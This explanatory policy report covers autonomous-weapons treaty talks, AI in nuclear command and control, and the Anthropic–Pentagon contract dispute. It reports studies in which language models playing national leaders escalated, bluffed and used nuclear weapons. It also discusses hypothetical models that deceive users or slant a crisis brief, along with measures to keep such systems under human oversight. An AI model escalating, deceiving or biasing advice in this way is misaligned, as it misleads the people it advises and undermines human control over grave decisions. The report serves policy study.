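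The experts now have two years to develop an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should be binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity to negotiate a binding agreement. In a statement quoted by ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026), it argued that AI systems had shown during 2026 that they could act beyond the control of their developers, testers and users. Three days later its president, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, called at the UN Security Council for hostilities to stay within the limits of human control.

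Nakamitsu's argument has merit, because the old mandate required only elements and the new one requires an instrument. But the change of verb matters less than the loss of any commitment to prohibitions. Without that commitment, the experts could meet their deadline with a non-binding summary of existing law.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians. The United States preferred to spell out how existing rules apply and to have states voluntarily share information about their practice. India warned against stigmatising new technology and asked for more time. Türkiye joined the consensus on the elements only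 after stating for the record that they created no new obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

Technology-neutral rules do have the advantage of covering new weapons. The 1977 rule against indiscriminate attacks applies to drones, so states did not need a new treaty to outlaw such attacks by them. A precise definition agreed in 2028 might be obsolete by 2035. A new treaty would also restrain only the states that joined and complied with it.

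By September, 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, supported negotiating on the basis of the experts' text. Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project, counts 130 states that favour a binding instrument in general. Austria argued that without one, each country would develop its own interpretation. South Africa, Switzerland and Panama also wanted negotiations, although Switzerland would accept a mix of binding and non-binding rules. France was willing to negotiate but would settle for a mandate that everyone could accept.

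Supporters and opponents of a treaty agree that forces must not use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. They disagree about weapons that comply when they work properly and a careful commander uses them. Supporters want to prohibit some of these anyway, much as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned blinding lasers without assessing whether each use was lawful. They have the better case for weapons that target people, because a machine cannot reliably tell whether someone on the ground is wounded, surrendering or taking aim. Their case is weaker for a missile that attacks only warships far out at sea.

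### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can veto its resolutions, but they are not binding. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, requested a report from the Secretary-General and passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The second, a year later, passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to informal consultations in New York.

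The third resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), urged the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign coalition, welcomed the 156 votes for it in the First Committee, where all UN members vote on disarmament texts before they go to the full Assembly. Five states voted against it, including Russia and the United States. The United States had supported the 2023 resolution.

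In October 2026, 163 states backed the next UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC interprets the resolution as a call to negotiate a legal instrument.

With such majorities, supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Løvold thinks they now have to. Russia, India, South Korea and South Africa oppose moving the talks, and a treaty without the largest military powers would leave most of the weapons unregulated. Members might also leave under pressure, as European states recently left the landmine treaty because of threats from Russia (Al-Monitor, 2026). Still, the landmine treaty made landmines disreputable even among some states that never joined, and a treaty on autonomous weapons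 could do the same for those weapons.

### Declarations and summits

Governments that reject binding rules have sometimes made political commitments instead. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It covers all military AI, including decision support, and asks states to conduct legal reviews, test systems throughout their life, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. As written, it therefore does more to address misaligned models than humanitarian law does, but it does not provide for inspections, reports or penalties.

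A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in the same year.

| Text | States that joined | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60, including the United States and China | Russia |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea | China, Russia, India |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60, including the United States | China, Russia |
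| Summit declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present, including Britain, France and Germany | United States, China, Russia |

The 2026 text affirms human responsibility for AI weapons and encourages risk assessments, testing, and sharing information about national oversight where states' security allows. These requests are modest, so the drop in support reflects governments' reluctance to promise anything more than it reflects the content of the text. A declaration can still help a ministry officer who wants money for testing, because she can cite her government's commitment, but it does little to reassure a rival that cannot check whether the testing took place.

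### When every strike is lawful

Humanitarian law protects civilians and limits suffering in war, but it was not written to keep wars from starting or escalating. Critics argue that rules built on it will therefore miss one of the main dangers of autonomous weapons, which is that they could start or escalate a war. For example, one country's drone on a tense border might destroy the other side's radar after mistaking its signal for preparation to fire. The other side's system might then strike the base that launched the drone, and within minutes both countries could lose aircraft, missile batteries and dozens of soldiers. If each strike hit a military target and harmed no civilians, a lawyer applying the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution might find that none of the strikes broke those rules.

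The UN Charter forbids countries from using force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. It provides a way to judge governments afterwards, but no guidance for engineers on how a weapon should react to a warning shot. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution lists miscalculation and escalation among its concerns. According to Human Rights Watch, the experts' text of September 2026 covers only humanitarian law, so it no longer addresses those concerns.

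Limits meant to protect civilians also slow escalation. A swarm of autonomous weapons confined to a small area for an hour, under an operator who can stop it, has fewer chances to start a war than one that roams a border for weeks. Countries can address the remaining risk of escalation through separate agreements. In 1972, for instance, the American and Soviet navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and to discuss incidents at regular meetings, without settling any dispute about which weapons were humane.

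The first half of this reply is true of limits on time, area and supervision, but not of every humanitarian rule. The ICRC's proposal to allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature would steer autonomous weapons away from buses and towards radars, missiles and warships. These are the targets whose sudden loss a government would be most likely to interpret as the start of a larger attack.

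Separate agreements look more promising, and the voluntary exchanges that the United States proposed could be a first step. But to prevent escalation, rivals would have to discuss how their systems respond to a radar signal or a warning shot. Armies guard those details because an enemy could use them to provoke a weapon or evade it. Two governments could more easily agree that autonomous weapons within a certain distance of their border will not return fire until a person approves. Neither could verify this by looking at the other's drones, but each would have grounds to treat a single unexplained shot as a possible malfunction and call the other before responding.

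## AI in nuclear command and control

No civilian AI law governs the systems that the nine nuclear-armed states would use to detect an attack and order a strike. Governments have instead promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and their firmest promises concern the launch. AI is more likely to affect the minutes before a launch, when officers interpret warnings and advise a leader who has little time to question them.

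### From sensor to launch

Outsiders know the American procedure best. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile later in its flight. Officers compare the signals and report how confident they are that an attack is under way. If commanders believe the attack is real, they brief the president on prepared options, usually by telephone, and the president alone decides whether to launch. If the president orders a launch, a command centre confirms the president's identity with a code and sends a short encrypted order to crews in submarines, bombers and missile silos, who check it before they launch.

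A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take half that or less. A president who wants to launch U.S. land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them may have under ten minutes to decide. An AI tool that saves two of those minutes is valuable, but the short deadline also leaves very little time to notice if the tool is wrong.

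| Step | What people do now | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Monitor satellites and radars | Separate missiles from sunlight, test rockets and faulty signals |
| Assessment | Judge whether an attack is real | Combine sensor data with intelligence and estimate confidence |
| Advice | Brief the leader on options | Summarise events, predict the enemy's response, rank options and targets |
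| Decision | Order a strike or wait | Decide in the leader's place |
| Transmission | Authenticate and send the order | Detect forged messages, route orders around damaged networks |
| Execution | Verify the order and launch | Launch without a crew |

No nuclear-armed state has given AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, according to *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, the Russian website Pravda.Ru's summary of a South China Morning Post report. The summary adds that the United States uses AI to help protect nuclear facilities from hackers, guard the arsenal, plan logistics and model conflicts. Of these uses, only conflict modeling is close to the advice a president would hear.

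In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, an automated system for passing launch orders to the missile forces if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to give the final order. Perimeter used fixed rules, not machine learning, so a ban that mentions only AI might not cover a modern version of it.

### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning computer displayed the launch of an American missile, then four more. It rated the warning highly reliable. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The two countries were on bad terms because three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

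Petrov reported a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and that he did not trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars showed no missiles, although it was too early for them to be conclusive. Investigators concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

Petrov had no better data than the computer, but he knew that new equipment can fail, and he knew something about how a country would start a nuclear war that the engineers had not put into the software. He was still unsure, and later put the odds of a real attack at about even.

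Petrov could not launch anything himself, though the episode is sometimes told as if he could. Even if he had confirmed the attack, his superiors might have waited for radar data. His judgment meant that they received one fewer alarming report on a tense night, and nobody can know whether that prevented a war. The decision also depended on who was on duty. Petrov, an engineer by training, said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to follow instructions.

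### Promises of human control

The United States made its broadest pledge in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in Techyes' *Ai nuclear weapon launch ban bill markey lieu beyer buck*. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge to warning, assessment and advice. The pledge still allows AI in those steps, because an officer who reads a model's conclusion and passes it on is in the loop.

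The Biden administration's 2024 framework prohibited using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 replaced that framework, and the prohibitions in its public text do not mention nuclear weapons. The requirement to keep a human in the loop is only defence policy. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's statement of it, and an unpublished order may keep it in force.

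Congress has put a narrower principle into law. Under a section of the NDAA for 2025, it is American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. The policy covers the transmission and execution of orders but not warning or advice. The section is only a statement of policy and contains no required tests or penalties.

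A 1971 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is binding but does not mention AI. It requires each party to maintain arrangements to "guard against the accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons", and to notify the other at once if its warning systems detect unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. A faulty early-warning model could trigger the duty to notify. But each party decides which improvements to its own arrangements are necessary, so the United States could not use the treaty to make Russia test a model.

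Britain, France and the United States promised "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use in a 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain also promised "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times in its defence AI policy that year, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. The reference to AI use shows that the British government wanted to keep the option of using AI in those systems.

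When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's official summary included the same point. This was the first time China had joined such a promise. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither government announced any way to check compliance.

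In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The nine opponents included France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Pravda.Ru reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the text and that these states objected to vague language that could restrict military development. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made a very similar promise in 2022, so they probably objected less to the principle than to other countries defining it for them.

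| Commitment | Operative words | Steps it reaches | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet agreement, 1971 | "guard against the accidental or unauthorized use" | All, without mentioning AI | Binding treaty |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "informing and executing" | All | Defence policy |
| France, UK and US, 2022 | "human control and involvement" | All | Political statement |
| UK defence AI policy, 2022 | "human political control" | Mainly decision | Defence policy |
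| NDAA for 2025 | "positive human actions" | Transmission and execution | Statute, but only a statement of policy |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "human control over the decision" | Decision | Political statement |
| General Assembly, 2025 | "human control and oversight" | All | Non-binding resolution |

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The United States and China agreed at a Washington summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Neither is specifically about nuclear weapons, but a working telephone line could matter more than a declaration if an AI warning model malfunctioned.

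Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). A nuclear launch is surely a major military action, although Bessent did not name it in that sentence. The Chinese account is vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for communication to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", without mentioning weapons.

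The governments do not appear to have published a joint text on the subject, so the Shenzhen understanding is weaker than the Biden–Xi statement, which both sides put in writing. A three-way declaration with Russia, released during the same visit, repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It set no date for the dialogue, and President Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

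### The launch ban before Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the NDAA for 2027, which Congress has not passed, would turn part of the American pledge into a legal ban. It would forbid the use of AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to text quoted by the Arms Control Association. Because the ban includes autonomous technology, it would also cover an automatic system with fixed rules, such as an American version of Perimeter.

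In 2023, a bipartisan group in Congress proposed barring the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacks "meaningful human control". In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would ban AI from launching or detonating nuclear weapons. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) says the decision should remain with the commander in chief.

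Congress has reasons to ban automatic nuclear launch even though no official proposes it. A ban would be harder to undo than a policy, and it would take effect long before a crisis, because the Pentagon could not lawfully build an automatic launch system and decide later whether to use it.

Some strategists want more automation. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), by Lowther and McGiffin, argues that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated response system. This problem is real for missiles in silos, which an enemy can target, but much less pressing for a country with submarines at sea, because the submarines would survive a first strike and could retaliate hours later. Giving the president more time to decide is safer than removing the president from the decision.

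Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would bar the Department of Defense from using AI for "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon", as well as for carrying out a launch or detonation. *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), from the senator's office, describes this as a ban on using AI to target or launch nuclear weapons. The committee did not include the targeting ban in its draft.

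Section 6 of the bill forbids AI for nuclear targeting and launch outright, but section 3 lists the same uses among "high-consequence" applications, which a senior official may approve after testing and legal review. A court would probably give priority to the explicit ban, and the listing may be a backup safeguard. Still, the drafters should remove the overlap so that Pentagon lawyers cannot cite it to justify a banned use.

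### What a launch ban leaves alone

The Senate committee's clause requires a person to make the decision, but AI could still supply almost everything that person knows. For example, a warning model could classify five flashes as missiles with 97% confidence. A language model could combine that figure with a doubtful intelligence report in a one-page brief that describes an attack as under way. Planning software could then rank three responses and predict that the country would lose its land-based missiles if it waited. If the president chose the top-ranked response four minutes later, the decision would still meet the clause's requirement.

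The clause probably does not forbid a model that advises the president. One could argue that such a model is used "for" the decision, but that reading would outlaw much of the software that filters noise out of radar signals, and the committee left out even the narrower ban on targeting. A court would have no chance to settle the matter during a crisis.

Gillibrand's bill would prevent the planning software from choosing targets, but perhaps not from recommending them. Section 4 allows AI to support "analysis, prioritization, recommendations" and other decision support, as long as it does not replace accountable human judgment. Section 3 lets officials approve the use of AI to recommend targets for lethal operations. The Pentagon could therefore argue that a model had only recommended a list of nuclear targets and an officer had selected them. González, quoted by Responsible Statecraft, called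 it "misleading" to suggest that the bill would "prohibit" the military's use of AI.

The bill would at least impose conditions on the forms of advice it permits. Its definition of high-consequence uses mentions "nuclear command, control, and communications". If the secretary of defense designated an early-warning model as one of these uses, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had been tested in realistic conditions, that it kept records and that operators could override it. Congress would normally receive notice 15 days before deployment. But early warning is not among the categories the secretary must designate.

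The bill would also make suppliers report what they learn about their own models. If a company discovered that the model behind the president's brief tended to deceive its users, it would have to tell the department within seven days, and the department would have another seven to notify the armed services committees. This would help with a misaligned model only if the company noticed the problem. The Senate committee's nuclear clause would not require such a report.

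Existing law on testing could miss AI in nuclear command and control altogether. The NDAA for 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that a system counts as major only if at least 500 Pentagon personnel use it each year. They warn that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. A tool that prepares nuclear options for a small staff could easily fall below the threshold.

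### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave in a crisis by having them play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) created eight fictional countries and had the same model run all eight in each game. In each of 14 turns, the model chose each country's actions from a list of 27, ranging from diplomatic visits to a nuclear strike. Games began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack, and the researchers ran ten games per model for each of these situations.

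All five models sometimes escalated, often suddenly, and tended to build up arms even in the peaceful setting. Nuclear strikes were rare. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 that its developer had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. Its output justified one strike with "We have it! Let's use it." The models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

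For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear-armed states, each against another model or a copy of itself. They played 21 games, with more than 300 turns in total. On every turn, a model announced its intentions and then chose its actual action, so it could bluff. Payne scored the actions on an escalation ladder, where 450 marked the first use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons and 1,000 marked a full strategic nuclear exchange. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes randomly made an action more escalatory than the one the model had chosen.

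Pravda.Ru reported nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95% of the simulated crises, while New Scientist gave the same figure as the share of games in which at least one side used a tactical weapon. Payne's paper reports that all the models made nuclear threats, but that individual models crossed the tactical threshold less often and full strategic war was rare. These results are compatible because a game counts as nuclear if either side uses a weapon.

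In two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, respectively, and the game randomly escalated each choice to 1,000, a full nuclear exchange. A player that habitually stops one step short of a full exchange therefore risks reaching one by accident.

The models also never made even a symbolic concession when they were losing, though they sometimes became less aggressive. Payne suggests that training may have left them able to learn escalation but not surrender, or that they treat every concession as ruinous for their reputation. GPT-5.2 was much less restrained in games with a deadline than in open-ended ones, which would be a drawback in an adviser for a decision that must be made in ten minutes.

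Other work suggests that small changes in a question can alter a model's advice. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. All of Payne's games were in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examined whether cultural associations in another language could strengthen restraint, and its subtitle recommends asking in Japanese.

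*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends testing of frontier models beyond escalation to proliferation and arms control. A defence ministry could use such benchmarks to put the same questions to each model it is considering buying.

These games are weak evidence about what would happen in a real command centre. No government has proposed letting a chatbot act as president. A model may recognise that it is playing a game, and games reward winning in a way that real nuclear crises do not. The fictional leaders had no generals to contradict them and no families at risk. Twenty-one games between three models are also too few to estimate how often any outcome would occur, and the models' developers have since released stronger ones.

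The results are more relevant to AI advice. A model that treats every concession as ruinous could bias a brief, for example by describing a pause as weakness or leaving out a face-saving offer. The president would see the recommendation but not the 20 turns of reasoning that would have exposed the pattern. Games between fictional presidents cannot show whether current models do this in realistic staff work, but armies could test it directly.

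### Would AI make false alarms rarer?

The case for AI in early warning is serious because several famous false alarms had simple causes. In November 1979, for example, data from a training exercise appeared on live American screens as a massive Soviet attack. Officers found no missiles when they checked the satellites and radars directly. Software that continuously compared all the sensors might have detected the error within seconds, and a model trained on satellite images might have recognised the sunlight that caused Petrov's false alarm. Getting a clear answer within a minute would give the president more time to think.

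In 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of the American command responsible for nuclear forces, said he expected AI to help commanders handle large amounts of data and decide faster. He insisted that it must never make the decision for them.

Engineers cannot train a warning model on real nuclear missile attacks, because none has occurred. They have to use test launches and simulations, and an enemy would try to make a real attack look different. Every past warning of a nuclear attack on the United States or the Soviet Union was false, so even an excellent system will produce mostly false alarms.

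Whether fewer false alarms make a mistaken launch less likely depends on how people respond to them. In a hypothetical example, a system produces one serious false alarm every ten years, and officers wrongly believe one in a hundred, so a false report of an attack reaches the leader once in a thousand years on average. If AI makes the alarms ten times rarer but officers come to believe one in five, a false report reaches the leader once in 500 years on average, which doubles the danger even though the sensors are much better.

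People tend to trust machines too much. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students did a simulated flying task with or without an automated aid. Those without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that mattered, while those with it missed 41% of the events it failed to point out. They also followed the aid's wrong advice about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges in front of them showed it was wrong.

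Soldiers make such mistakes too. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado aircraft as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Petrov doubted his computer partly because it was new. An officer whose warning system has been right for ten years would have much less reason to doubt it.

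Training people about AI can help, though a little training may do harm. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too readily, while those who knew more were better at judging when to rely on it. Presidents seldom have time to become experts, so it is more important to train the officers who brief them.

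Keeping the human check independent of the AI would also help. American officers look for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, normally satellites and radar, because the same fault is unlikely to affect both. If a single model interprets both signals, one error can produce two apparent confirmations. A safer design would show officers the original radar data before the model's assessment. Pravda.Ru describes proposals to physically isolate launch systems from the networks that run analytical AI, and to pass intelligence to command centres only through one-way links with a person at each.

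A defence ministry could also send officers simulated false alarms without warning, before and after installing a new model, and count how many they believed each time. Gillibrand's bill comes closest to requiring this because it would train accountable decision-makers on how a system fails, but it would not require anyone to measure whether they could still recognise a failure.

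## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract limits

Where no statute restricts how a government uses an AI model, the only outside limit may be the supplier's usage policy, the part of the contract setting out what customers may not do with the model. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, disagreed over two such limits. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and the company went to court.

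### The limits in the early contracts

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of it undisputed. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users, through partner companies' platforms. In July it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. By February 2026 Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*.

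Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, it cleared the company to support top secret projects while the limits were in force.

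### From "any lawful use" to the designation

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its limits and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract through which the department buys AI services.

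Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording for three months. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation would treat Claude as too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act would imply that national defence depends on it.

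Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He issued the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest contract wording that "we are very close here". A day later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

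### Who decides what a lawful army may do

The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic authority. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts set the legal limits on how they fight, but nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the Pentagon in court, makes the argument more carefully. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

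The Pentagon also worries that a supplier's limit could fail soldiers in an emergency. Michael told the court that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer with seconds to stop incoming drones would not have time for that call. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, a contract that required such calls even occasionally would be badly designed for combat.

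Some officials have described the limits too broadly. On 20 November, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. According to the court, only two limits were still in dispute when the talks collapsed, and neither was a general ban on military work.

Anthropic agrees that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and says it never objected to a particular operation. Amodei wrote to Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be, and that the company based the proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models fail. On mass surveillance, he argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law does not address. For example, the Pentagon's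 clause would allow a model to analyse location records bought without a warrant, if government lawyers considered that lawful.

The reliability argument deserves weight because a developer usually knows its model's faults better than the customer does, but it applies only to current models. If a later version of Claude passed realistic tests in a weapon, Anthropic would have to drop the limit or find another reason for it. The surveillance argument would hold however good the models became, but it is about what the law should be, and a company has no more right than any other citizen to decide that.

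Anthropic, like any supplier, is free not to sell for a purpose it rejects, and the Pentagon is free to buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the two could have parted in February without either changing its position. The lawsuits concern the government's decision to do more than change suppliers.

### Two statutes and two results

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Congress passed Section 3252 of the military code to protect defence systems from hostile suppliers, and it defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) refers instead to "any person" who may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

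| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Blocks the government's measures while the case proceeds; the government appeals |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit (federal appeals court in Washington) | Refuses to suspend the FASCSA designation, but speeds up the case |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Rules for Anthropic on most claims and sets aside the section 3252 designation |
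| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the FASCSA designation, 2–1 |

The April ruling depended on the war with Iran. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had little evidence. The Pentagon had argued in a four-page justification that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. By August the government had largely abandoned that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but it still argued that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for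 its speech, and had denied it a fair procedure beforehand. She also held that section 3252 did not empower Hegseth to bar defence contractors from all business with the company, though the Pentagon remains free to choose its AI supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, however, upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a different statute, FASCSA. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating its design under FASCSA's definition. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It also rejected Anthropic's free speech and fair procedure claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing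 that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. They do not stop defence contractors from using Claude in their civilian business, or bar Anthropic from the whole federal government.

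The majority's reading could affect many other suppliers, because AI companies commonly train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, it argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The statute does limit the secretary's power by requiring findings that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But judges who defer to the executive on national security will seldom overturn such findings.

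The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to do so.

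### NSPM-11's two clauses on suppliers

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum names no company, but Nguyen and Horowitz link its demands on suppliers to the Anthropic dispute.

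Claude Gov seems to have met most of this requirement already. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An installed model does not change by itself, and a new version must pass tests by the Pentagon and cloud providers before it replaces the old one. The clause therefore matters more for a company that runs a model on its own servers for the government and could cut off access.

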